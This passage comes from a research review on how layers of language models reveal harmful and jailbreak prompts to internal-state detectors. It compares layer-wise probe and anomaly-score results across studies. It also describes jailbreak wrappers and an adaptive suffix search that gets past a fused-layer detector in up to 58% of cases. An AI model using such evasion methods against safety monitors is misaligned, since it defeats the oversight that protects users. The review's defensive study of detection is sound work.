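| 24 (0.75) | 99.5 | 93.5 | 98.5 | 97.8 | 92.1 | 95.4 |
| 31 (0.97) | 99.5 | 88.5 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 90.8 | 93.4 |

Layer 0 here is the output of the first layer, so attention has already been applied once. For plain requests, accuracy rises through the early layers and then levels off. On Llama-2 it is 99.5% at every layer from 16 to 31, while on Vicuna it declines somewhat at the end. For "jailbroken" prompts, accuracy instead peaks in the middle, at layer 13 or 14, then falls by five to six points by the last layer on Vicuna and Mistral but by less than one point on Llama-2.

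The probes scored between 99.5% and 100% on the other eight attacks, including AutoDAN, PAIR and GCG, at every layer of all three models, so these attacks can't show which layer is best. The probes were trained on all nine kinds of attack and could probably detect the wrappers from simple features available after one layer. Mia and colleagues don't report a false-positive rate for each layer or test harmless requests inside the same wrappers.

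### What fusing several layers adds

Liu and colleagues also tested detection at each layer after changing the wording around harmful prompts. They added prefixes or suffixes that called the content fictional or artistic, inserted irrelevant phrases such as "Flowers are blooming", or asked the model to imagine being a detective. Detection was consistently high on unmodified prompts, but the changes caused large drops at particular depths, and no layer was reliable against all of them. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, prefixes had little effect on detection in early layers but sharply reduced it in deeper ones, while suffixes mostly affected the intermediate layers.

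They combined layers for this reason. Their method, Sentinel, first discards layers whose probes have a low AUROC. It then lists each remaining layer's average score under each type of change and selects layers whose lists differ. Suppose three layers have the scores (0.9, 0.8, 0.2), (0.9, 0.7, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.9) under three changes. The first two lists have a cosine similarity of 0.99, so the method keeps only whichever of those two layers has the better probe. The third list has a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the first, so the method keeps the third layer too. A classifier then takes the selected layers' hidden states, joined end to end, as input.

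| Model | Layers in the model | Selected layers | Average accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 1, 3, 6, 10, 12, 19, 21 | 0.933 | 0.900 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 1, 3, 6, 8, 14, 20 | 0.905 | 0.878 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 3, 4, 9, 12, 19, 24, 31 | 0.914 | 0.900 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 1, 4, 7, 12, 16, 21, 28, 32 | 0.937 | 0.929 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 20 | 0.928 | 0.902 |
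| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 1, 6, 9, 11, 20 | 0.937 | 0.918 |

Of the 38 selected layers, 22 are in the first third of their models and only six are between 50% and 70% of the way through. The method selects layers that differ from one another, so this doesn't show early layers are the best individual choice. But it fits poorly with the advice to read mid-depth layers.

The averages cover four test sets, three of which contain prompts written for image generators. Accuracy on the fourth, a mixed set of toxic and neutral texts, was about 0.84, but flagging every text would score about the same, because the reported precision and recall imply that about 84% of the texts are harmful. On a separate set of jailbreak and prompt-injection attacks, Sentinel's accuracy was 0.91, against 0.72 for JBShield, the best of three other detectors that read a model's internal states.

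None of these tests compares Sentinel with its own best single layer, so they don't show how much accuracy fusion adds. Liu and colleagues show a t-SNE plot in which harmful and benign prompts overlap at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B but separate once several layers are combined. Overlap in a two-dimensional plot doesn't mean a probe would fail in the full space. When Liu and colleagues replaced the selected group of layers with a less suitable one, accuracy fell from 0.932 to 0.903, so the exact choice of layers mattered only slightly.

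The best evidence for fusing layers comes from a test in which the attacker knows the detector. Liu and colleagues ran a search similar to GCG for suffixes that would make harmful prompts look benign. The search succeeded every time against a single layer, taking 13.1 steps on average, but succeeded in at most 58% of cases within 500 steps against the fused detector. Lowering the score at one layer often raised it at another.

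A 58% success rate still leaves the detector open to attack. The paper calls such attacks effectively infeasible, citing a further search that never succeeded. But that search also required the attacker to keep the prompt's hidden states close to those of the original, refused prompt, which a real attacker has no reason to do.

Liu and colleagues also compared positions. On one of the image-generator sets, averaging over all tokens gave an accuracy of 0.332, about 0.6 lower than using the last token. They attribute this to dilution, but dilution alone should only move accuracy towards chance. An accuracy so far below one half suggests that the averaged classifier also had a badly placed threshold or had learned a pattern that reversed on the new prompts.

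### Refusal words in the second half of the model

A score that measures the coming refusal favours different depths. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, studied models that accept both images and text, including LLaVA-1.6-7B, which has 32 layers. They applied the logit lens to each layer's hidden state at the final token, then compared the resulting vocabulary scores with a list of refusal words:

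F(ℓ) = cos(W · h(ℓ, final), r)

The vector r has a 1 for each word such as "sorry" or "unfortunately" and a 0 for all others. The method needs no trained probe, only a few safe and unsafe examples for choosing the layers. Jiang and colleagues averaged F over each group at every layer, subtracted the safe average from the unsafe one, and kept the range of layers where this gap was larger than at the last layer. If five layers had gaps of 0.00, 0.01, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.02, they would keep the third and fourth.

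On LLaVA, the rule selected layers 16 to 29, or relative depths of 0.50 to 0.91. The separation was greatest at layers 22 to 24, at a relative depth of about 0.72. The paper describes the signal as rising in the middle layers and declining towards the end, but if the layers are divided into thirds, the peak is in the last third.

Jiang and colleagues then tested the choice by adding up F over different sets of layers. The AUROCs were:

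| Layers included | Harmful text (FigTxt) | Harmful text inside images (FigImg) | Mixed image attacks (MM-SafetyBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except the selected range | 0.630 | 0.502 | 0.750 |
| All | 0.861 | 0.640 | 0.960 |
| The selected range | 0.925 | 0.830 | 0.977 |

Choosing the range added 0.19 to the AUROC for harmful text inside images, but less than 0.02 on the easiest set. The paper gives no error estimates for these figures, although a gain of 0.19 is unlikely to be noise.

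This comparison doesn't show how the last layers perform alone, because the first row pools the final two layers with the whole first half of the model. The early layers could account for most of the poor result. The selection rule also excludes the last layer, because a layer must have a larger gap than the last layer to be selected. Any score based on refusal words puts early layers at a disadvantage, since a hidden state can contain information about harm long before the model starts to form a reply.

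In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues multiplied the weights of layers 16 to 29 by 1.2. The model then refused 49 harmless queries that contained alarming words, up from 33. This suggests that these layers influence refusals, but the researchers report no matching test on other layers.

### Signals that are strongest near the end

Several results suggest that the last layers best reveal jailbreak attempts. Kadali and Papalexakis (2025), in *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?*, compared early, middle and final layers in GPT-J, a 28-layer base model, and Mamba-2, a 64-layer state-space model. Instead of attention, Mamba-2 uses a "mixer" that carries information forward from token to token in a running summary.

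They used every token position. For each layer, they stacked the vectors of all prompts into a three-dimensional table X and approximated it as a sum of R simple patterns:

X(t, i, k) ≈ Σ aᵣ(t) · bᵣ(i) · cᵣ(k), over r = 1 to R

Here t is the token position, i the coordinate and k the prompt. Each pattern combines a profile over positions, aᵣ, with a direction, bᵣ, and cᵣ(k) measures how strongly the pattern appears in prompt k. An ordinary classifier takes a prompt's R values of c as inputs. The positional profiles work somewhat like pooling weights, but they are fitted without labels.

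Kadali and Papalexakis tested 240 prompts on GPT-J and 400 on Mamba-2. They used five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the prompts serves once as the test set. The table shows F1 in percent. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. "Layer output" and "block output" correspond most closely to the hidden state, while attention and mixer outputs are intermediate results within a layer.

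| Representation and classifier | Early | Middle | Second to last | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (layers 5, 16, 26, 27), attention output, random forest | 80.4 | 92.5 | 94.5 | 90.1 |
| GPT-J, layer output, random forest | 70.0 | 70.0 | 79.2 | 90.4 |
| GPT-J, layer output, logistic regression | 53.7 | 75.4 | 75.4 | 91.7 |
| Mamba-2 (layers 7, 32, 62, 63), mixer output, random forest | 79.0 | 93.5 | 80.2 | 81.5 |
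| Mamba-2, block output, random forest | 77.0 | 83.5 | 86.7 | 82.7 |

GPT-J's layer outputs gave by far their best results at the last layer, where all four classifiers scored between 90% and 93%. With a random forest, the attention outputs already gave good results at the middle layers and changed little afterwards. With the other three classifiers, they stayed near 77% at every depth. The paper concludes that attention outputs are more informative than layer outputs. This held for every classifier at five of the six layers tested, but at the last layer the layer outputs scored higher with all four.

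GPT-J wasn't trained to refuse, so an approaching refusal can't explain the late rise. The jump from one layer to the next is surprisingly large, 11 to 21 points depending on the classifier. Part of it could come from a change in the scale of the vectors just before the output, since this method may be sensitive to scale. Mamba-2's mixer shows the opposite pattern, with F1 about 12 points higher in the middle than at the end.

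In a larger follow-up, *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) examined every layer of eight models, including GPT-J and Mamba-2, with R fixed at 20. This time, jailbreak and benign prompts became reliably separable in early layers. Both studies used prompts from the same public dataset, so the earlier study's weak results in GPT-J's early layers may be due more to its small sample or choice of R than to a lack of information in those layers.

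The jailbreaks in that dataset are mostly personas, role-plays and instructions to ignore safety rules. The method also needs prompts with the same number of tokens. Padding short prompts to fit would reveal their length, which a classifier could use at any layer.

The follow-up also tested whether skipping the layers with the strongest signs of a jailbreak would stop attacks. On a version of Llama-3.1-8B with its refusal training removed, skipping layer outputs with a jailbreak probability above 0.7 stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and disrupted 6 of 100 benign replies. Skipping only attention outputs stopped 61 and disrupted 8. Incoherent replies counted as stopped attacks, so the test doesn't show that the skipped layers were specifically responsible for compliance.

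*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* reports a steadier rise. At each layer, the method finds a direction that separates harmful from benign prompts and projects the last token's hidden state onto it. The projection grows continuously with depth for harmful prompts, but stays flat or moves up and down for benign ones. The directions were stable across random splits of the data, with cosine similarities above 0.97.

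The paper's detector uses the whole curve, computing seven features, including the slope, the curvature and the layer where the rise begins, and passing them to a network with only 288 parameters. Across eight test sets, its average F1 on each of four models was 2.3 to 4.1 points above that of earlier methods based on hidden states. In their ICML workshop slides for *HERALD*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) criticise those methods for using a single fixed layer and discarding the information in the others.

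A projection can rise with depth even if late layers separate prompts no better than earlier ones. Suppose harmful prompts average 2 and benign ones 0 at layer 10, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. If the averages are 6 and 0 at layer 30 and the standard deviation is 3, the gap between the averages has tripled, but the AUROC is still 0.92. Some of the rise could come from hidden states growing longer with depth, as they often do because each layer adds to them.

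The signal from jailbreaks may peak at an earlier layer than the signal from plain harmful requests. Hoffend (2025) measured how far harmful prompts differed from benign ones in Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers. For plain harmful requests, the difference grew until layer 77. For jailbreaks, it peaked around layer 66, at a relative depth of 0.83, and fell by 51% before the output. These results measure the size of the difference, not how accurately a detector could use it.

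Agarwal's pooling benchmark gives further reason not to assume that one layer is best for every model. On its text concepts, mean pooling worked best at layer 31 of 32 for Llama-3.1-8B, layer 28 of 42 for Gemma-2-9B and layer 16 of 32 for Mistral-7B. Some of this variation arises because the benchmark tested only three layers per model, and none after layer 24 for Mistral.

### Peaks, plateaus and measurement error

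The table gives the depths at which each method worked best. For *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, it gives the depth where the signal was largest.

| Study and model | Position | Type of score | Best relative depth | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, 52B model | one vector per prompt | anomaly score | around 0.5 | middle layers best |
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | last token | probe | deeper layers | high from the first layer, then a plateau |
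| Mia and colleagues, plain requests, Llama-2-7B | last token | probe | 0.50–0.97 | rise, then a plateau |
| Mia and colleagues, plain requests, Vicuna-7B | last token | probe | 0.69–0.78 | rise, then a small decline |
| Mia and colleagues, "Jailbroken", three models | last token | probe | 0.41–0.44 | low peak |
| Jiang and colleagues, LLaVA-1.6-7B | final token | similarity to refusal words | 0.69–0.75 | broad peak |
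| Kadali and Papalexakis, GPT-J layer outputs | all tokens | classifier on tensor patterns | 0.96 | jump at the last layer |
| Kadali and Papalexakis, Mamba-2 mixer | all tokens | classifier on tensor patterns | around 0.5 | middle best of six layers tested |
| *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* | last token | projection onto a harm direction | last layers | steady rise |
| Agarwal, three models, text concepts | mean over tokens | probe | 0.50, 0.67 and 0.97 | best of three layers tested |

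Moving a detector a few layers would noticeably hurt it at only some of these peaks. On Llama-2, Mia and colleagues' probe caught 199 of 200 plain requests at each of the last 16 layers, so calling any one of them the best would be arbitrary. On Mistral, the best layers beat the last layer by one prompt.

If a detector catches a share p of n prompts, the standard error of that share is roughly √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.95 and n = 200, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about three points either way. Many differences between neighbouring layers are smaller than this margin.

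Comparing two layers on the same prompts can be more precise, but only if the study reports which prompts the probe missed at each layer. On Vicuna, the probe missed 13 plain requests at layer 24 and 23 at layer 31, but the published totals don't show how many it missed at both. If the 23 include all of the 13, the probe missed ten more requests at layer 31 and caught no new ones, which would happen by chance only about once in 500 comparisons. If the probe missed entirely different requests at the two layers, a gap of ten or more would occur by chance more than once in ten comparisons.

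Sampling error can't explain the larger gaps in the tensor study, such as GPT-J's jump at the last layer (240 prompts, with a standard error of around two to three points) and the 12-point advantage of Mamba-2's middle mixer layers (400 prompts). But Kadali and Papalexakis tested only layers 6, 7, 31, 32, 62 and 63 of Mamba-2's 64, so the advantage could be limited to two layers or extend to about thirty.

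Scores at neighbouring layers can also differ by more than random error would suggest. On Mamba-2's block outputs, a support vector machine scored 89.0% at layer 62 and 79.2% at layer 63. Hidden states normally change gradually between layers, so part of that gap probably comes from the decomposition or the classifier. A second run with different random settings would show how much, but the study reports only one score per layer.

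## Why middle layers often separate harmful prompts best

In most of these comparisons, detection improved through the first third or half of the model, then fell, levelled off or kept rising. An explanation for why middle layers work best has to account for both the early rise and the later decline, while allowing for the many cases where detection levelled off instead.

There are three main possible explanations. A model may represent meaning in its middle layers. Jailbreaks may leave the early signs of harm intact and change only how later layers use them. Or late layers may contain just as much information about harm, but in a form that makes distances between prompts less useful for detecting it.

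### Wording, then meaning, then the next word

The most common argument is that early layers encode a prompt's wording, middle layers encode its meaning, and late layers encode the word that should come next. Whether a request is harmful depends on its meaning, so the middle layers should best separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested every layer of several models on 32 tasks that involve classifying, grouping or ranking texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average gain was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. Comparing the best of many layers with one fixed layer slightly favours the intermediate layers, but that is unlikely to explain a 16% gain.

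To explain the gain, they measured how widely a prompt's tokens spread out at each layer:

S = −Σ pᵢ · log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the total spread along direction i. With two directions, S is 0.69 if their shares are equal and 0.06 if the shares are 0.99 and 0.01, in which case the tokens lie almost along a single line. In Pythia, a family of open base models, this entropy dips in the middle layers. Skean and colleagues suggest that the model discards detail there and keeps what matters. But Mamba, a state-space model, and BERT, which reads text in both directions, had no comparable dip. Their intermediate layers still outperformed their last ones, so the dip can't fully explain why middle layers do better.

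The results on image models are better evidence about the late layers. In four models that don't predict an image piece by piece, performance kept improving towards the last layer. In AIM, which predicts each patch of an image from the earlier ones, performance peaked in the middle layers. This suggests that predicting the next item causes the late decline, although the models differ in other ways too.

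Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, measured intrinsic dimension, the number of independent features needed to describe a set of points locally. A crumpled sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of two, even though each point on it has three coordinates. Their estimate compares the distances from a point to its nearer and farther neighbours. In d dimensions, the number of neighbours within a radius r grows roughly as r to the power d, so reaching twice as many neighbours takes a radius larger by a factor of

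r(2k) / r(k) ≈ 2^(1/d)

A ratio of 1.41 implies two dimensions, and a ratio of 1.07 implies about ten.

They measured intrinsic dimension at the last token of 20-token passages in five base models, each with 32 layers. In four models it rose from about layer 6 or 7 and had mostly fallen by layer 20. In OPT the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. When they shuffled the words, the dimension stayed low at every layer, so the peak seems to depend on processing meaningful text.

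Middle layers can be both compressed, as Skean and colleagues found, and high-dimensional, as Cheng and colleagues found, because the first finding is about the entropy of tokens within one prompt and the second is about how much prompts differ from each other, measured by intrinsic dimension.

Cheng and colleagues also trained probes at every layer. As the dimension rose, the probes became worse at identifying a sentence's length or whether it contained a particular word. Probes for swapped words, out-of-place words and reversed clauses reached or came close to their best accuracy in the layers where the dimension peaked. So did classifiers for toxic comments and for the sentiment of film reviews.

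These results support the first two parts of the division of labour, but they support the claim about late layers less well. Probes for particular words recovered after the peak, as expected if the model is preparing to produce a word. But accuracy on the tasks about meaning, toxicity and sentiment mostly stayed high through the remaining layers, so preparing the next word doesn't seem to require discarding the meaning. On this evidence, the accuracy of a trained probe for harm should rise and then level off, as it did for Mia and colleagues' probes on plain requests to Llama-2.

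The decline that Skean and colleagues found in late layers may be partly due to the tasks they used. Grouping and ranking texts usually depend on distances between whole vectors, whereas a trained classifier can use only the relevant directions.

### Harm, or any concept

If this argument is right, the same pattern should appear for any concept that depends on meaning, not just harm. Cheng and colleagues' sentiment classifier did behave much like their toxicity classifier. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review of how models' layers compare with brain activity, describes a similar pattern in multilingual models, where representations of different languages grew more similar until about three quarters of the depth, then less similar. The first and last layers therefore seem more tied to a particular language than the layers between them.

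Prompt injection is a test case closer to jailbreaks. In these attacks, an attacker plants instructions in text that a model retrieves through a tool. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) compared attacks with clean versions of the same text in new applications. The middle layer was a reasonable default for this concept too. It was best in three of six models, and its AUROC was 0.04 below the best layer's in two others and 0.08 below in Qwen3.5, where early layers did best.

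*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) supports the claim that early layers mostly show wording or topic. A probe at layer 8 separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.643, but separated two collections of harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.866. A probe at layer 16 separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.933. But the layer-16 probe wasn't responding to harm alone. With a threshold meant to block about 1% of ordinary instructions, it blocked 26% of the benchmark's harmless prompts.

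*False Sense of Security* (2025) found no advantage for the middle layer. Probes at the first, middle and last layers all did very well on familiar data and failed about equally badly on new data. On Llama-3.1-8B, the middle-layer probe scored 99.6% on familiar data and 31.7% on new data. The probes may have relied on wording alone, so the middle layer may still contain information about meaning.

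Trained probes also often do well in later layers. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) used only the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B and reached an F1 of 99% on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial and ordinary prompts. In *NeuroBreak* (2025), probe accuracy on harmful prompts strengthened with attacks rose from 76% in shallow layers to 93% in later ones. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) places its probes at about two thirds of the model's depth, which it describes as the point where a linear classifier most easily separates malicious from benign prompts.

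The division of labour between layers explains fairly well why detection improves through the early layers, but not why it gets worse again for some jailbreaks.

### Early signs of harm that survive the jailbreak

A jailbreak usually wraps a harmful request in other text. If the early layers represent the harm and the added text only changes later processing, the jailbreak's activations should at first resemble those of other harmful prompts, then resemble those of harmless prompts as processing moves toward compliance. A detector would then work best on the layers before that change.

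*EEG-Defender* (Zhao, Dou and Huang, 2024) plots the hidden states of 60 harmless prompts, 60 plain harmful requests and 60 jailbreaks from four attack methods. At layer 6 of 32, the jailbreaks were near the harmful requests. By layer 12 they had moved slightly towards the harmless prompts, and at layers 28 and 32 they were closer still.

The researchers then trained classifiers at every layer on harmless prompts and on harmful prompts that the model had refused, all from a public chat demo. They tested the classifiers on jailbreaks that the model had failed to refuse. On both Llama-2 and Vicuna, accuracy stayed above 80% up to layer 12 and was much lower in later layers.

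Part of that decline comes from the choice of prompts. All the harmful training examples led to refusals, and none of the test jailbreaks did, so the late-layer classifiers may have learned to recognise refusals. Those layers could still contain information about harm.

The early signal is useful in practice, whatever its source. A defence based on it counts how many early and middle layers classify a prompt as harmful and refuses the prompt if the count passes a threshold. This defence cut attack success by about 85%, compared with about 50% for the best earlier defences, and had little effect on ordinary use.

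Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, deleted runs of consecutive layers from four models, gave the shortened models 100 plain harmful requests, and recorded which deletions made them answer. Most of the layers involved were early ones, and almost none of the late layers mattered. The researchers then edited layers 4 to 6 in Llama-2-7B and layers 2 to 6 in Mistral-7B, which they treated as the main safety layers.

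Refusing a plain harmful request therefore depends on early layers. But deleting an early layer also changes the input to every later one, so the harm could become recognisable only in those later layers. The deletion test used no jailbreaks, so it can't show that signs of harm still appear in early layers when a jailbreak is used.

For jailbreaks, the same study applied the logit lens to each layer and computed

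T(ℓ) = score of the harmful reply's token at layer ℓ / highest token score at layer ℓ

If a layer gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.6 and "Sure" 0.4, and the model then replies "Sure", T is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Several late layers had high values of T, though some layers still gave refusal words a relatively high probability. The definition of T partly guarantees high values in late layers, so they don't by themselves show that the model turns towards compliance late. If the model picks its highest-scoring token, T must equal 1 at the last layer, and neighbouring layers usually resemble the last one.

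### Ranking a jailbreak's neighbours

In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tracked the change using ranks, which don't depend on a two-dimensional plot. At each layer, they sorted 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts by their distance from a new prompt's last-token state. If the nearest three are harmful, harmful and harmless, the nearest harmless prompt has rank 3 and the nearest harmful one has rank 1. Subtracting the harmful rank from the harmless rank gives 2, and a positive difference means the new prompt looks more harmful than harmless.

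For AutoDAN jailbreaks, this difference crossed zero repeatedly. The jailbreaks looked most harmful at layers 16 to 20 and moved closer to harmless prompts after about layer 22. In a 32-layer model, these layers are at relative depths of 0.50 to 0.63 and about 0.69.

Both studies found a drift in the late layers, but they differ on where the signs of harm are strongest. Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that jailbreaks start near harmful prompts, but their description of the layers places the strongest resemblance in the middle, which would directly explain a middle-layer peak. EEG-Defender's plots instead suggest reading layer 6, an early layer at a relative depth of 0.19.

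Zhang and colleagues argue that any single layer is unreliable because the most revealing one varies with the model and the prompt. Their detector instead learns the usual sequence of ranks across layers from harmless prompts and flags unusual sequences. Its average AUROC across ten attacks on Llama-2-7B was 0.94.

### Does the signal fall at the end?

The 51% late decline that Hoffend found for jailbreaks in Llama-3.1-70B may have more to do with the wrapper than with harm. The measurement used three versions of each prompt:

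signal(ℓ) = distance(base, variant) − distance(base, paraphrase)

For most categories, the base was a benign request and the variant a harmful one. In the published jailbreak example, however, the base is "How do I break into a car?" and the variant is the same question after a fake system message, so the signal measures the effect of that message. Its decline in late layers could mean that the message has less effect there, with no loss of information about harm.

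The summary figures also fit poorly with strong early recognition. Of the 300 prompt sets, 286 had a clearly larger signal after layer 50 than in the first 20 layers. Sixty of the 300 sets were jailbreaks, so at least 46 jailbreak sets showed this pattern. For most jailbreaks, the late signal was therefore below its peak but still larger than the early signal. Hoffend notes that a control is missing, in which a harmless request, such as one about baking bread, comes with a similar fake system message.

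*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* found that its score did not decline in late layers, even for jailbreaks. On Llama-3.1-8B, the score was near zero until about layer 8 and reached 0.4 or more in late layers. The score is a cosine, so growing vector lengths can't explain this rise.

Its directions come from labelled examples in WildGuardMix, which includes adversarial prompts, so they can capture whatever distinguishes harmful prompts at each layer. EEG-Defender and Zhang and colleagues instead measured how closely prompts resemble plain harmful requests. A jailbreak can stop resembling those requests and still be easy to identify along another direction.

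### Closer to harmful prompts, but outside their cluster

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*. They plotted the last-token states of 32,507 prompts in Vicuna-7B, including successful jailbreaks from seven attack methods. By the low layers, the jailbreaks had already moved outside the region occupied by refused harmful prompts, and the shift was largest in the low and middle layers.

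The two accounts use different tests. EEG-Defender asks whether a jailbreak is closer to harmful or harmless prompts, and Gao and colleagues ask how far it has moved out of the harmful cluster. Suppose harmful prompts centre on (0, 0) and harmless ones on (10, 0) at both an early and a late layer:

| Layer | Jailbreak's position | Distance to harmful centre | Distance to harmless centre |
|---|---|---|---|
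| Early | (3, 8) | 8.5 | 10.6 |
| Late | (7, 3) | 7.6 | 4.2 |

The jailbreak is closer to the harmful prompts at the early layer and closer to the harmless ones at the late layer, as EEG-Defender found. It is also farther from the harmful centre at the early layer than at the late layer, as Gao and colleagues found. If harmful prompts rarely lie more than two units from their centre, the jailbreak is well outside their cluster at both layers. A jailbreak can therefore shift far from the harmful prompts at an early layer and still be closer to them than to the harmless ones.

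Gao and colleagues say jailbreaks are closer to harmless prompts in the middle layers and partly overlap the harmful region in the deep layers. Zhang and colleagues found that jailbreaks resemble harmful prompts most in the middle layers and less in later ones. Both findings concern the same kind of resemblance, so the choice of test can't explain this part of the conflict.

Gao and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement in earlier work to small samples. When they repeated EEG-Defender's analysis at layer 27 with 60 prompts of each type, jailbreaks lay close to harmless prompts. With 500 of each type, jailbreaks lay apart from both harmless and harmful prompts. But 60 prompts are enough to locate a group's average along any one direction to within about 0.13 standard deviations. A larger sample matters mainly because it can change the mix of prompts and the directions that the plot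 displays. The studies also used different models and attacks, and two-dimensional plots distort distances. Computing Zhang and colleagues' ranks on Gao and colleagues' prompts would remove most of these differences.

In a second experiment, Gao and colleagues moved the hidden states of harmful prompts a distance r in a random direction and recorded how often the model still responded safely. Safe responses dropped sharply once r passed a threshold, which was between 10 and 20 at layer 0 and larger in deeper layers. They concluded that the region in which the model detects harm is smallest in the early layers. But hidden-state vectors tend to get longer with depth, so the same shift is relatively smaller in a late layer. Dividing r by the typical vector length at each layer would show how much of the trend comes from this difference in scale.

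Their defence gives some independent support for using early and middle layers. It limits extreme coordinates at layers chosen by an automatic search, which mainly selected layers 5 and 12 in Vicuna-7B and layers 2 and 12 in Llama-2. As with Kumar and Ahuja's changes, though, the best layers for altering a reply may not be the best for a detector.

### Why distances may work worse in late layers

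An anomaly score can get worse in later layers even if a trained probe does not. A proposed explanation is that late hidden states have very large norms, a few coordinates dominate the distances between them, and much of their variation relates to predicting the next word. The shift caused by a harmful prompt would then be small compared with the differences between ordinary prompts.

The greater length of hidden states in the last layers is, by itself, a weak explanation for why middle layers separate harmful prompts better. If every hidden state at a layer became ten times longer, every distance there would also become ten times larger, and the ranking of prompts by distance would stay the same. Length interferes with detection when it varies between prompts for reasons unrelated to harm, or when a detector adds raw distances from several layers and those from the last layers outweigh the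 rest.

The claim about dominant coordinates depends on the model and often predicts the wrong result. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) found that extreme values in layer outputs appear in shallow layers, persist through the middle and diminish in the final layers. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that one or two directions can account for 50% to 90% of the variation in the middle layers of models such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, where values reach about 8,000. In Llama-3-8B, values grow gradually to only 30 or 40, and it takes hundreds of directions to account for the same share of the variation at every depth. If dominant directions were the main problem, distance scores should perform worst in the middle layers of models like Qwen2.5-1.5B.

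The effect also depends on the score. A few coordinates with a larger spread can dominate a Euclidean distance, but a Mahalanobis distance, full or diagonal, corrects for that spread.

Token position could also matter. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* found extreme values mainly at the start of a text and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. Many requests end with a full stop, so a detector that reads the last instruction token may encounter extreme values more often than one that reads content words.

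The most plausible part of the argument is that variation tied to the next word makes harmful prompts harder to separate in late layers. The last layer's state has to determine the next token, and Cheng and colleagues' probes for particular words improved again in late layers. Suppose harm raises a score by 2 on average, and scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is then 0.92, but it falls to 0.68 if differences in the next word raise both standard deviations to 3. A trained probe could avoid this loss by giving no weight to the directions that encode the next word, provided that harm also shifts the state along other directions.

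### The closest direct test

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, compared several scores at every layer of two small Qwen models, each with 24 layers. The main score uses the direction c in which 200 ordinary prompts vary most and measures the angle between c and a new prompt's last-token state:

θ = arccos(h · c / ‖h‖), where c has length one

Dividing by ‖h‖ removes the effect of length. An angle far from the ordinary average in either direction counts as anomalous.

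This score's AUROC for separating harmful from ordinary prompts was above 0.88 at every layer and varied by less than 0.08 across layers within each model. Five of the six model versions did best at layer 20, at a relative depth of 0.83, and the sixth did best at layer 10. These results don't suggest that late layers are bad for anomaly scores in general.

Straight-line distance from the average ordinary prompt gave more mixed results. In some versions of Qwen2.5, it worked nearly as well as the angle score. At some layers of both models, harmful prompts lay closer to the average than ordinary ones did. A detector that flags prompts far from the average would fail at those layers, even though the two groups remain easy to separate.

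These results may not carry over to jailbreaks. All the harmful prompts were plain AdvBench requests. Their angles varied far less than those of ordinary prompts (a standard deviation of about 0.03 radians, against 0.27 in one model family), and Llorente-Saguer suggests that AdvBench's narrow sentence pattern may be the reason. The score also separated AdvBench from XSTest perfectly, but AdvBench consists of commands and XSTest mostly of questions, so sentence form could explain that separation too.

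No one seems to have tested directly whether late-layer statistics cause the decline for jailbreaks. A test could apply straight-line, angular and Mahalanobis distance scores and a trained probe to the same jailbreaks at every layer. If only the distance scores declined, the statistics would be a likely cause. If the probe declined too, information about the attack would probably be getting harder to extract.

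### Predictions for base models and token positions

The explanations make different predictions for base models and for the two positions near the end of a chat prompt.

| Explanation | Base model | Last instruction token | Template token before the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning is clearest in the middle | harm emerges by the middle and fades late | same pattern | same pattern, with the reply's first word taking over late |
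| Jailbreaks change only later processing | no late turn from refusal to compliance | signs of harm persist | successful jailbreaks look harmful early and harmless late, failed ones look harmful throughout |
| Late statistics hinder distances | distance scores decline late, probes don't | small decline if the model expects the message to end | larger decline, because ordinary replies begin in many ways |

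The early rise is well supported in base models. Cheng and colleagues found it for toxicity, although accuracy then levelled off where the argument predicts a decline. Llorente-Saguer detected harmful requests slightly better in base models than in their chat versions (AUROCs of 0.964 against 0.950, and 0.959 against 0.942), and removing the refusal direction from the chat models made almost no difference. A model therefore doesn't need to have learned to refuse for plain harmful requests to be detectable. The high scores in late layers count against a general decline in anomaly scores, and GPT-J's layer outputs gave their best results at the last layer. The main studies of late drift all used chat models, so the prediction that base models lack it remains open.

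Whether signs of harm survive a jailbreak at the last instruction token depends on the attack. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that the signs survived some jailbreaks. Chua and colleagues found them as late as layer 27 under DAN, but not under PAIR or CodeAttack. The signs can therefore persist into late layers, but a jailbreak can affect them as well as the reply.

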